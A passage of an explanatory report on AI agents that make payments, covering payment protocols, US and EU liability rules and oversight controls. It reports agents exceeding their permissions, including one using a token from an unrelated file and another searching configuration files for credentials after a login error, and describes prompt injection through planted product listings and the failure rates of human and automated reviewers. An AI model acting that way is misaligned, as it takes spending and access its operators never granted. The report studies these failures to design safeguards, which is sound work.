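Card networks have adapted their existing systems instead. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, briefly describes Mastercard Agent Pay, which gives an agent a token linked to a card and restricts how the agent may use it. The network authorises each payment separately, so it can refuse any of them, but this makes the system a poor fit for very frequent, small purchases.

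AP2 can work with such tokens, because a wallet can pass the user's mandate to the card network and receive a restricted token in return. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes another standard, which Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created. It also uses payment tokens when agents buy things for people.

One advantage of cards is their existing dispute process. AP2's first version deliberately stayed close to that process and added mandates as extra evidence. PayPal suggests that its systems could attach mandates to card payments, which would show card issuers that an agent was involved and help merchants in disputes. A merchant could use the choir's mandate to argue that the secretary had authorised the purchase, so better evidence won't always help the buyer.

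The table compares the systems.

| System | Proof of permission | Who checks it | If the purchase is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe Projects | Stripe vouches for the user and supplies a payment token | Stripe and the provider | The user presumably complains to the provider |
| AP2 | The user approves the order or a set of limits, usually with a signature | The wallet, seller and payment processor | The signed records serve as evidence under the payment network's rules |
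| x402 | The agent signs the payment | The seller's server | The blockchain proves only that the agent paid |
| Agent card tokens | The user delegates limited use of the card | The card network | The card network's dispute process applies |

### Authorised purchases that nobody wanted

The misspelled domain is an example of what Zhang and colleagues call weak intent binding. A system can connect a payment to a price and a recipient without connecting it to the result the user wanted. They warn that an agent may also find a fake seller with a convincing listing and make a technically valid payment to the wrong party.

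The survey also describes misuse under valid authorisation, in which an agent uses a real permission for the wrong purpose. An attacker can cause this by planting text that steers the agent's choices in the web pages, messages and product listings it reads. A mandate limits the loss but can't detect the misuse. If a malicious listing leads the choir's agent to buy a useless domain for $19.99, the purchase still passes every check.

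Small payments can also add up. If a user allows $20 for each purchase and sets no total limit, an agent can spend $600 on 30 valid purchases. Some authorisation rules do limit total spending. Zhang and colleagues include rules with cumulative limits in their own classification, and AP2 has a budget for repeated payments, so their claim that authorisation rules do not capture cumulative spending is too broad. However, these limits apply to a single wallet or mandate, so an operator whose agent uses Stripe Projects, a cryptocurrency wallet and a card token has to add up the spending across all three.

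Another weakness is that payment and delivery are often separate, so an agent may move on after paying even if the seller has delivered nothing. Mao and colleagues cite a claim that a platform called Virtuals had handled more than $3 million in transactions between agents with no escrow or verification. The figure is unaudited, comes from people proposing a standard to fix the problem, and doesn't show how many buyers failed to get what they had paid for.

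In escrow, a third party holds the money until the seller delivers. Virtuals' payment protocol uses another agent to judge whether the work meets the agreed terms. This could help with a missing delivery, but the judging agent can make mistakes, or an attacker may take control of it. The choir's secretary can check more easily by looking up the domain herself, since a receipt shows only that the agent paid for it, not that it works.

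The records also provide limited accountability, because they can show which key approved a payment but not why the agent chose that seller, or whether a mistake began with the model, a web page or the user's instructions. More detailed records would make mistakes easier to investigate, but Zhang and colleagues note that on a public blockchain, such records would also reveal more about what an organisation buys and from whom.

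In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) argues that the important question is whether every significant step stayed within the mandate of the person or organisation the agent works for. This is a good test for catching an agent that exceeds its authority, but it would not catch the misspelled domain.

Stricter enforcement would not prevent this kind of mistake either. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a wallet controlled by a program on a blockchain. The program would release money only if the agent had a signed mandate or kept to a rule, such as spending no more than $10 a day on cloud services. It would reject the choir's $35 domain but pay for the misspelled one. Acharya acknowledges that an agent could still act "in undesirable ways" within its limits and recommends careful mandates, but the secretary could write one that prevented the mistake only if she foresaw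 it.

### Little evidence from real use

Nobody has shown how often these systems let through a purchase that the user didn't want. Acharya reasoned about possible attacks but did not test working agents. The survey by Zhang and colleagues sorts designs by how they work and where they could fail, but does not measure how often they fail.

There may also be few real purchases to study. In a survey describing early 2026, Mao and colleagues called AP2 a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation. They found that x402 had early users, and they rated the Machine Payments Protocol the most mature system they surveyed. In April, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its passwordless login standards. Lumar, a company that sells website analysis, reported in July that AP2 had many listed partners but no verified use by outside companies in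 live systems. Lumar's tracker is a weak source, but its report is consistent with the survey's description of AP2.

The domain in Cloudflare's video is therefore a rare public example, and a single purchase can't establish an error rate. A useful experiment would give agents several hundred shopping tasks with signed limits, then count the purchases that passed every check but were wrong. The Wall Street Journal's shop agent bought a live fish with money it had permission to spend, which suggests that the experiment would find some purchases of this kind.

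### The pause before paying

These systems are a clear improvement on giving an agent a card number. The agent can't leak a card number it has never seen, and a signed record is better evidence than the agent's own account of what it did. A default limit also protects people who never think to set one. If a working $100 limit had applied to the DN42 agent's AWS account, its operator would have lost about $100 instead of facing a bill for $6,531. The same limit would have stopped Albergotti's run of almost a hundred $5 top-ups after 20.

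The argument against payment systems built for agents is that they remove a step, typing in a card number, that made a person stop and look. Payment pages usually show what the customer is buying, the price and whether the charge will recur, though they were not designed to supervise agents. Someone at the checkout in Cloudflare's demonstration might well have noticed that the domain ended in .cc.

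The pause can also show what a payment would change. Twilio is one of the providers in Stripe Projects, and Stripe advertises that users can upgrade plans from the command line. The climbing gym's agent might be able to upgrade a trial account this way before the owner learned that the trial had been protecting her from a faulty program.

People don't always use the pause well. Grigorev knew his agent was about to run Terraform's destroy command and let it. Many people also enter their card details without reading the page carefully. An agent waiting for someone to pay can't continue its work, or may waste hours trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

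Pausing for approval is more worthwhile for some purchases than for others. If approving a purchase takes 30 seconds and the user's time is worth $40 an hour, each approval costs about 33 cents. For a $12 domain, approvals recover their cost if they catch at least one wrong domain in every 36. That is a low threshold, especially as a misspelled domain could cost the choir far more than $12 if it appeared on printed posters. Asking the user to approve a one-cent weather forecast would cost 33 times as much as the forecast.

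Payment systems can keep the pause for domains and subscriptions and still use payment tokens and limits. AP2 already has a mode in which the user approves the final order. A system like Stripe Projects could show the user each domain or subscription before buying it and allow small metered charges up to the monthly limit. The choir's secretary could then read the domain name before paying for it.

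## Who pays when an agent spends without permission

If the choir's secretary reads "Larkfeild" on the order and approves it, she has little reason to complain about the spelling later. But she might never see the order, or the agent might ignore her $20 limit and the payment might still go through. Even then, the agent used credentials she had given it, and the registrar delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

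Her bank has to decide whether the payment was authorised. Contract law separately determines whether she owes the registrar money, so a buyer could get a payment back from the bank and still owe the seller.

### Lending a debit card to an agent

Suppose a father in the United States gives an agent his debit card details and asks it to buy his daughter a kite for at most $40. The agent buys a $380 racing drone from an honest shop, which delivers it on time.

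Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits how much a consumer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. The rule defines this as a transfer that somebody else starts "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given an "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account.

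The father furnished his card details, so he probably has no claim against his bank. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. The consumer is "fully liable" until they notify the bank. The bank had no part in the $40 limit that the father and the agent agreed on. If he tells the bank on Monday that the agent may no longer pay, he should not be liable for a second drone on Tuesday. Telling only the agent would not protect him in the same way.

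It probably wouldn't help him to argue that the exclusion covers only people and that an agent is a program. If the agent is just his tool, he started the transfer himself, so it was not unauthorised. If the company that runs the agent counts as the person he gave the card to, the exclusion applies.

Theft is different because, under the CFPB's commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if someone obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. A hostile web page could create a harder case. If the page tricks the agent into revealing the card number and a thief uses it, the father has a good claim because he never gave the thief his card. His claim is weaker if the page gets the agent to pay a fake shop, because he chose to trust the agent that made the payment. The commentary does not discuss either situation.

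Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, suggests that banks may unwittingly be covering the losses from agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also makes them correct "errors", which include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. The argument is weak in the father's case, because his bank sent the right amount to the right shop. It would be stronger if the bank had sent $3,800 instead.

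### Why a credit card gives the buyer more room

Under the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z, which cover consumer credit cards, a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the cardholder told the agent it could do, and implied authority is whatever else the job requires. Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder's conduct would lead the shop to believe the agent may do. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, says this standard arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

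However, a credit card customer can also dispute goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The father could refuse delivery of the drone and dispute the charge. His argument would be much weaker if he had already used the drone.

The table compares the father's position with each card. The usual caps on his losses come from Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*.

| What happens | Debit card | Credit card |
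|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card details and buys a drone | Unauthorised, with his loss capped at up to $500 if he gives adequate notice | Unauthorised, with his loss typically capped at $50 |
| The agent ignores the $40 limit and buys a drone | He is fully liable to the bank | Probably authorised, but he may be able to dispute the purchase if he refuses the drone |
| The agent buys another drone after he has withdrawn its permission with the bank | Unauthorised | He has a stronger argument that it was unauthorised |
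| The agent buys a $35 kite that never arrives | Authorised, so he has to rely on the shop or the card network's rules | Authorised, but he can dispute the failed delivery |

When a credit card customer wins a dispute, the merchant usually bears the loss. Goodwin warns that some customers will claim a failure of delivery when they simply regret the purchase. Merchants can also lose disputes over authorisation if they can't produce enough evidence of it, and Mondaq's article predicts that some will block agents until the industry accepts a standard form of proof. Signed mandates are one candidate. In the father's dispute, a mandate would help him if it set a $40 limit and help the shop if it set no limit.

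### Businesses and metered bills

Consumers are protected by Regulation E and can dispute a credit card purchase that was not delivered as agreed. A company that lets an agent send bank payments has less protection. Commercial payment orders and all wire transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form. The company and its bank can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code from a particular device. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the company is generally bound by the payment order even if nobody authorised it. An agent that holds the device can therefore commit the company to a payment its directors would have refused.

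The card rules are also poorly suited to metered cloud bills. AWS charged the DN42 operator's card only after the agent had used the servers. The operator had agreed to such charges when opening the account, so the dispute is whether the operator owed AWS $6,531. If the card issuer had reversed the charge, AWS could presumably still have claimed the debt or suspended the account.

### Contracts that no human reads

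In most of the United States, an operator can't avoid the bill for rented servers by arguing that no human agreed to rent them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that, according to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted. Its section 14 allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An individual can also form a contract with an electronic agent, such as when someone buys a book from an automated shop. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* is one state's enacted version of the rule.

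According to the Act's official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They treat an electronic agent as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed rules, such as a factory's computer reordering parts. But they foresaw that software might learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

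Section 14 establishes that software can make a contract but does not settle whether a particular contract is binding. The ordinary law of mistake still applies, and US courts are generally reluctant to excuse one party's mistake unless the other party knew or should have known about it. A request for five large servers looks like an ordinary order. If a customer who normally spends $10 a month requested 5,000 servers, the provider would have more reason to suspect a mistake, but an automated system may accept the order without anyone looking at it.

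### Consent and authentication in Europe

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. For most electronic payments, the bank must also carry out strong customer authentication, in which customers prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the customer must also be aware of the amount and the recipient.

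A purchase made while the customer is asleep doesn't easily fit this. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, which discusses the similar UK rules, suggests three solutions. The bank could turn the customer's original authentication into a token for later payments. It could authenticate the customer once, when they authorise the agent. Or the customer could add a shop to a list of trusted recipients, so that later payments there need no new check.

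All three show that the customer once agreed to something, but they are much weaker evidence of agreement to a particular purchase. If the father lived in Paris and had put the shop on his trusted list, the bank's check would not distinguish a kite from a drone. The article says that whether such an arrangement complies will depend on its substance as well as its form, and that no UK guidance specifically covers liability for agents' payments.

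PSD2 protects businesses less than consumers, because a bank and a business customer can agree to drop several of its rules on unauthorised payments. In 2023, the European Commission proposed replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. PSD2 still applies until the new rules take effect.

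The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, presented on 11 November 2026, deals with shopping agents more directly. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that consumers would have to choose, when they first use an agent, whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none, and could change that choice later. The father could let the agent buy anything under $40 and require it to ask about the rest.

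Whatever the consumer chose, the agent would have to disclose any conflict of interest, such as a payment to its provider for proposing a purchase, and get the consumer's confirmation before buying.

Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal, and its rules would not apply until 12 months after the final law enters into force. The proposal also leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so if an agent misreads an instruction, who bears the loss will depend on which of the 27 national legal systems applies.

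### Refunds and goodwill credits

Cloud providers deal with much of this uncertainty in their contracts. AWS's standard customer agreement has long made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. Google Cloud's terms also make customers responsible for any use of their accounts. Since such terms apply even when a stranger steals a customer's key and uses it, they clearly apply when an agent uses that key.

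A provider must still refund any charge that has no basis in the contract. If it charges for ten servers when the customer ran five, it must return the extra charge. A goodwill credit, by contrast, is a reduction the provider chooses to give on a bill it considers valid. The provider decides the amount and need not treat the next customer the same way.

The 71 per cent reduction in the DN42 bill appears to have been a concession of this kind, while OpenAI gave Albergotti nothing for the top-ups his agent made in a loop. In a third case, which did not involve an agent, a student named Lyahn Wang wrote on Google's developer forum about an £11,550 Google Cloud bill. She had trained a model on her chat history with her boyfriend so that it could answer like her. She expected to pay $150 to $200 and had set a £5 budget alert, but the alert arrived several hours after she had found out about the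 bill.

Google gave her a partial goodwill credit that reduced the bill to £2,887.72, almost exactly a quarter of the original. She says the remaining bill equalled 16 months of her disposable income and that Google told her its decision was final. She could have asked a court to enforce a refund that Google owed her, but she could only ask Google to increase a goodwill credit. Three cases reported by customers can't show how generous providers usually are, and people may be more likely to write about a bill when they are still unhappy with it.

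### A loop written by Google's own agent

In June 2026, someone posted a harder case on Google's developer forum under the title *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*. According to the post, the user asked the building agent in Google AI Studio to write a web application, and the agent wrote a loop that called the Gemini API and never met its stopping condition. The user says they ran the code without changing it, and that it made a large number of paid calls before they could stop it.

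The user asked Google to waive the charges. They say Google Cloud's billing support could not handle the dispute and sent them to the forum. The post does not include the amount of the bill or any decision from Google.

Unlike in the case of the father's drone, the agent here did not buy anything. It wrote a program that the user then started, so the calls were probably authorised in the ordinary sense. The user complains that Google supplied a faulty program and then charged them for running it.

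Google has several good arguments for charging the user. The calls used the user's account, and Google presumably did the computing they requested. The user chose to run the program and could have read it first. Spending caps had been available in AI Studio since March, and a cap would probably have limited the bill, though not necessarily to zero. If customers could cancel charges by blaming generated code, Google would have to investigate how each program was written, because a developer could ask for a program that makes a million calls, use the results, and then claim the calls were a bug.

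The user can reply that a tool that writes applications is most useful to people who can't easily write or check the code themselves. Google chose what the tool could produce, and it also sold the calls. It could set a default limit on calls for every new program and let the user remove the limit later. If each call costs two cents, a limit of 500 would cap the loss from a loop at $10. This change would protect every user of the tool instead of relying on each of them to notice the fault.

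The user has a stronger argument in fairness than in law. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, suggests asking which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If the post is accurate, that was probably Google. But no law requires that party to pay in a case like this, and the contract makes the customer responsible for use of the account. The user would have to show that Google broke its own agreement or a consumer protection law, or that the tool was legally defective. Showing a defect would be difficult because US courts often reject product liability claims when the only harm is a financial loss.

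Who should pay would also depend on what the user did and what the calls produced. AI Studio's conversation record could show whether the user had asked for repeated calls, and the saved code could show whether they had edited the loop. Google's logs could show how many calls produced something useful. If the program had made 200 successful calls before it got stuck and 40,000 afterwards, Google could reasonably charge for the 200 and waive the charges for the rest.

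### Banks move the risk to customers

In October and November 2026, several large US banks told customers that they would have to pay for their agents' mistakes. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes Well Fargo terms, effective from 24 November, under which customers may use agents at their own risk and every transaction an agent starts counts as authorised. JPMorgan Chase's terms from January 2027 are similar, though the bank says it will not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. Citigroup also bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions.

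The banks' main argument is that an agent with a customer's password is a security risk, because the bank can't tell it from the customer and gives it the same permissions. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, warns that a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent reads could lead it to empty an account, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

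Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out of customer accounts. An agent could move savings from a checking account paying 0.1 per cent to an account paying 3.3 per cent or more, which by one estimate could cost banks $47 billion a year. Banks' fears of theft may still be justified, but IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses.

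The new terms may change less than they appear to. Regulation E already makes the father liable for payments by an agent he has given his card to, until he notifies the bank. If Wells Fargo used its terms to charge him for payments after that, he could argue that the regulation protects him. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) says more generally that banks' warnings do not automatically override federal consumer law. It also reports that the retailer Target now treats purchases by agents as authorised by the customer, which could make it harder for the father to complain to the shop.

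### Should the agent's maker pay?

Some officials want AI companies to pay more of the cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional hearing in September that making AI creators liable "for what they build and generate" was the best way to guarantee safety. FedScoop reports that in November a senator asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who should pay if a rogue agent makes an unauthorised transfer. She declined to say, adding that the technology was still developing and many questions were unanswered.

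At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports that a state enforcement attorney warned that an agent's terms of service might not fully protect its maker from lawsuits. Both statements are officials' opinions and do not create a right to compensation.

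Consumer groups have concentrated on consent. In its *POSITION PAPER DFA* (October 2025), the Portuguese association DECO argued that people are too often unaware that an automated system has formed a contract for them, and asked for explicit consent suited to digital services. The EU's proposal partly meets this demand by giving consumers a choice about confirmation, but those who turn it off could still learn about a contract only when the goods arrive.

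Six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for shopping agents in September 2026. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their complaint that liability is unclear and that the dispute process leaves out some of the companies involved. For example, a card dispute is mainly between the customer's bank and the shop, so the company whose agent bought the wrong item may not have to respond to the dispute.

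Wagman thinks payment companies and AI labs are unlikely to solve this themselves, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. She compares the problem with the introduction of chip cards, when the card industry shifted certain losses from counterfeit cards to whichever party had not adopted the technology. A similar rule could make an agent's provider pay if it had not enforced the user's spending limit. The father would then recover his money without proving how the model made its choice. The rule would not help with a bad purchase within the limit.

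### What the courts have not decided

The closest court decision is about computer access and did not decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted a temporary order that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. William Fry reports that, on the evidence so far, the court treated the user directing the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems under a federal computer crime law. An AI company could use similar reasoning to argue that an agent's purchase is the user's purchase.

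In *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, Greenwood gives an argument for making each party pay: the consumer gave the agent the card, the agent made the purchase, and the merchant already has duties to prevent fraud. He says there is no definitive ruling on who must pay. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a proposed US law, the AI AGENT Act, also leaves open how to divide losses when an agent with a verified identity acts without authorisation.

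Goodwin considers the legal position fairly clear between customers and banks but unresolved between users and agent providers. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that matches every preference the user selected but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could say any sensible person would have understood that the connection had to be possible, while the provider could say the user never set a minimum connection time.

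A court would have to decide such a case from what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive. Card networks have begun to require some of these records. Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep details of the transaction. Following these rules should protect a provider from the network's fines, but not from a claim by the user. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that many disputes will depend on which side can prove its version of events. The father should therefore keep a copy of his request for a $40 kite outside the agent's chat history, which its provider controls.

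## What oversight an agent that spends money needs

The father's copy of his request helps him only after the drone has arrived. An operator can also set controls that act before an agent spends anything, while it works and after it finishes. Each control misses some mistakes, so the operator needs to know which.

### Narrow keys and firm limits

InfoQ recommends running each agent in its own account, with short-lived keys. If the agent's key works only in that account, the agent can't accidentally damage the operator's live database or its backups. The key should also allow only what the task requires. An agent that publishes a website may need to start a small server, but it doesn't need to create users or call every AI model the provider sells.

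An expired key stops new requests, but servers already running keep adding charges. The expiry date also has to be close. The DN42 agent said its AWS key would expire the following week. At the bill's average rate of $272 an hour, seven days would have cost about $45,700.

An agent may try to get around the limits on its key, as PocketOS's agent did when it used a token from an unrelated file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another agent that got a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. So the operator has to keep other credentials where the agent can't read them and prevent it from changing its own permissions.

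The agent also needs limits on what it can rent and how much it can spend. An operator who bans large servers also needs to limit the number of small ones, since a hundred servers at 5 cents an hour together cost $120 a day. To limit spending on model calls, an operator can use a gateway, a program between the agent and the AI company that counts the cost. Cloudflare (2026) sells one that prices each request and, by default, blocks further requests once spending reaches a daily, weekly or monthly limit.

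Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control* shows how to combine several limits on each engineer's key: a warning at $300 a month, a block at $400 and a maximum of 500 requests a minute. These numbers suit cheap calls, but the accounting agent that reportedly ran up $50,000 paid about $3.33 a call. At 500 calls a minute, it would have gone from the warning to the block in about four seconds.

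When an agent hands work to helpers, their budgets have to come out of its own. *Concordat* (2026), a system for running agents, subtracts each helper's budget from the agent's, so the two can't spend the same dollar. An early version mistakenly accepted negative amounts, so an agent that gave a helper minus $50 would have gained $50.

Overlapping rules can also undo a limit. Under *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, a purchase goes ahead if any one active policy permits it. An operator who sets a $10 limit for ordinary days and forgets to remove a $500 emergency policy has in effect set a $500 limit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends the safer order of checking prohibitions first, then permissions, and sending everything else to a human.

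Spending limits block useful requests along with wasteful ones. In an experiment with agents that paid for online services, *APEX* (2026) found that a spending policy cut total spending by 27.3 per cent, but only 52.8 per cent of requests succeeded. The policy worked as designed, but it included no measure of whether a request was worth the money.

### Estimating the cost first

The cost estimate for a server should cover the whole time it is likely to run, and an ordinary program can calculate it from the provider's price list. For model calls, the cost of similar past tasks is a better guide than the agent's own forecast, which tends to be too low.

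Some costs, such as traffic from a website that might become popular, have no obvious upper limit. The estimate should list these separately instead of leaving them out. The DN42 agent's first five servers probably accounted for only a small part of its bill, so an accurate price for them alone would still have been misleading.

An estimate stops nothing by itself. A program has to compare it with a limit, or a person has to read it and decide.

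### When to ask a human

Suppose p is the probability that a purchase is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of having someone review it. If the reviewer catches every mistake, a review saves p × L on average. The operator should therefore ask for one when:

p × L > c, or equivalently L > c ÷ p

If the error rate is 1 per cent and a review costs $5, the approval threshold is $5 ÷ 0.01, or $500. The agent can make smaller purchases without approval.

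*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a similar argument about checking AI output. It ranks items by how likely they are to be wrong, how much damage they could do, whether a review could help and what the review costs. In its test, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on one measure, so the gain from adding the other factors may be modest.

The $500 threshold fails when an agent repeats the same mistake across many small purchases. Suppose it buys 400 domains at $12 each, for a total of $4,800. If each purchase has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about four will be wrong, at a cost of $48. Reviewing all 400 at $5 each would cost $2,000, so it makes sense to skip the reviews. But an agent that misunderstands its task may get all 400 wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance of that, the expected loss is still $48, but a single $5 review near the start could prevent most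 of it.

The approval threshold should apply to the agent's total spending since the last review rather than to each purchase. With a $500 threshold, an agent that has spent $490 without asking must ask before buying another $12 domain. This also prevents it from avoiding approval for a $900 purchase by splitting it in two. The total has to include every account and card the agent can use.

Deletion needs a separate rule, because the formula depends on numbers that the operator doesn't have. The command that deleted Grigorev's course platform cost nothing to run. If a database is worth $100,000 to its owner, a $5 review is worthwhile unless the chance of error is below 1 in 20,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was that low, the owner would need to see about 60,000 deletions without a mistake. Few operators will ever have such a record, so the agent shouldn't have permission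 to delete anything that holds data. A person can make those deletions after checking that a backup works.

### Do people read what they approve?

The formula assumes an attentive reviewer. Claude Code used to ask its users before running most commands, and they approved 93 per cent of its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 per cent. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

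Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

These results probably understate how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with an automated reviewer. Still, the testers caught so few dangerous commands that real operators could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

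*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people without software backgrounds on more familiar decisions. Participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel, with no real money or files at stake. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who reviewed every action individually blocked about 60 per cent of these, but 11 of them allowed an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass and 12 allowed the agent to permanently delete an old timesheet.

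If reviewers catch 60 per cent of mistakes, the $500 threshold rises to about $830, and if they catch only 5 per cent, it rises to $10,000. Such a low catch rate is a reason to ask reviewers less often and make each request easier to judge, not to let an agent spend $10,000 unchecked.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. When the reviewer stayed reliable for 25 requests, the safest policy referred 64 per cent of actions to them and let 42 per cent of dangerous actions through, while referring every action let 57 per cent through. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer's attention falls, so the simulation can't establish how many requests a real person can handle, but it shows how asking for more approvals could make a system less safe.

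A request to spend money should also show the item, the seller, the full expected cost, whether the charge recurs and whether the operator can undo it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make the command's effect clear.

People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes and only 3 per cent of single actions. Rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a change, so the gap doesn't prove that people catch more errors by reviewing plans. But someone reading "rent five large servers for a hobby network" has a better chance of seeing the problem than someone reading one command at a time.

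Human supervision can help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, even if they hadn't identified the trick. But they focused on the agent's actions and noticed less of the rest of the page.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that operators plant mistakes to measure how closely reviewers are paying attention. A company could add a fake request for a $300 domain to the approval queue once a month. If the reviewer approves it, the company learns that bad requests can get through review, without spending the $300.

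### What automated reviewers miss

A second model can also approve or block each action. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. The reviewer missed 17 per cent, or about nine, of a harder set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. Ambiguous requests are a particular weakness. When Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the system on deliberately ambiguous infrastructure tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, it missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped.

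The text of a command may also reveal too little about its effects. Grigorev's destroy command would have looked the same whether the state file described the duplicates or the live platform. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran commands in a disposable copy of the workspace and judged their effects, which reduced harmful outcomes to 6.7 per cent, compared with at least 14.8 per cent for existing systems. That method can't undo a purchase or a cloud deletion, because both happen outside the copy. For Terraform, the equivalent is a preview of what the command would delete.

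Automated review doesn't help much if it refers the hard cases to a careless person. In one version of Yan's test, a model correctly flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46 per cent of them.

Anthropic also claimed in its announcement that none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with planted instructions had succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of that claim, and the comparison with human reviewers needs it too. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

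### Stopping, checking and cleaning up

A stopping rule limits the cost of repeated failures. If Anthropic's reviewer blocks Claude Code three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code asks a human to take over, or ends the run if no one is available. An operator could apply the same limits to failed attempts of any kind, and stop the agent at the first refusal that mentions payment.

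The counter has to be outside the model and survive a restart. A second rule is needed for an agent that fails in a slightly different way each time, such as a $10 limit on spending without a new passing test or published page. Any such rule will sometimes end a run that would have succeeded. Operators should test the rule before relying on it. *Concordat*'s early version let an agent continue after its dollar budget had run out.

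Stopping an agent doesn't shut down its servers or verify its claims. The operator should check the result through a channel the agent doesn't control, but a poorly chosen check is falsely reassuring. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and looked at the output, but when they missed a hidden defect, they had missed it because they never produced the evidence that would expose it. They were about as confident when a task's defect was hard to find as when it was easy. Before the agent starts, it helps to decide what the operator would see if its report were false.

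The last step is to clean up what the agent created. The operator should work from the provider's log, because the agent's own list may be incomplete. Labelling each test server with an expiry date lets a scheduled program stop it when the date passes. A stopped server still costs a little for storage, but the operator can restart it if somebody needs it.

The program can miss servers that have no labels or are in another region. Deleting servers automatically would be much riskier than stopping them; Grigorev lost his platform during a clean-up.

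### Which controls would have helped

The next table gives judgements, not test results. Each control is judged as if the operator had set it up sensibly and used no others. "Prevented" means the control would have avoided all or nearly all of the harm.

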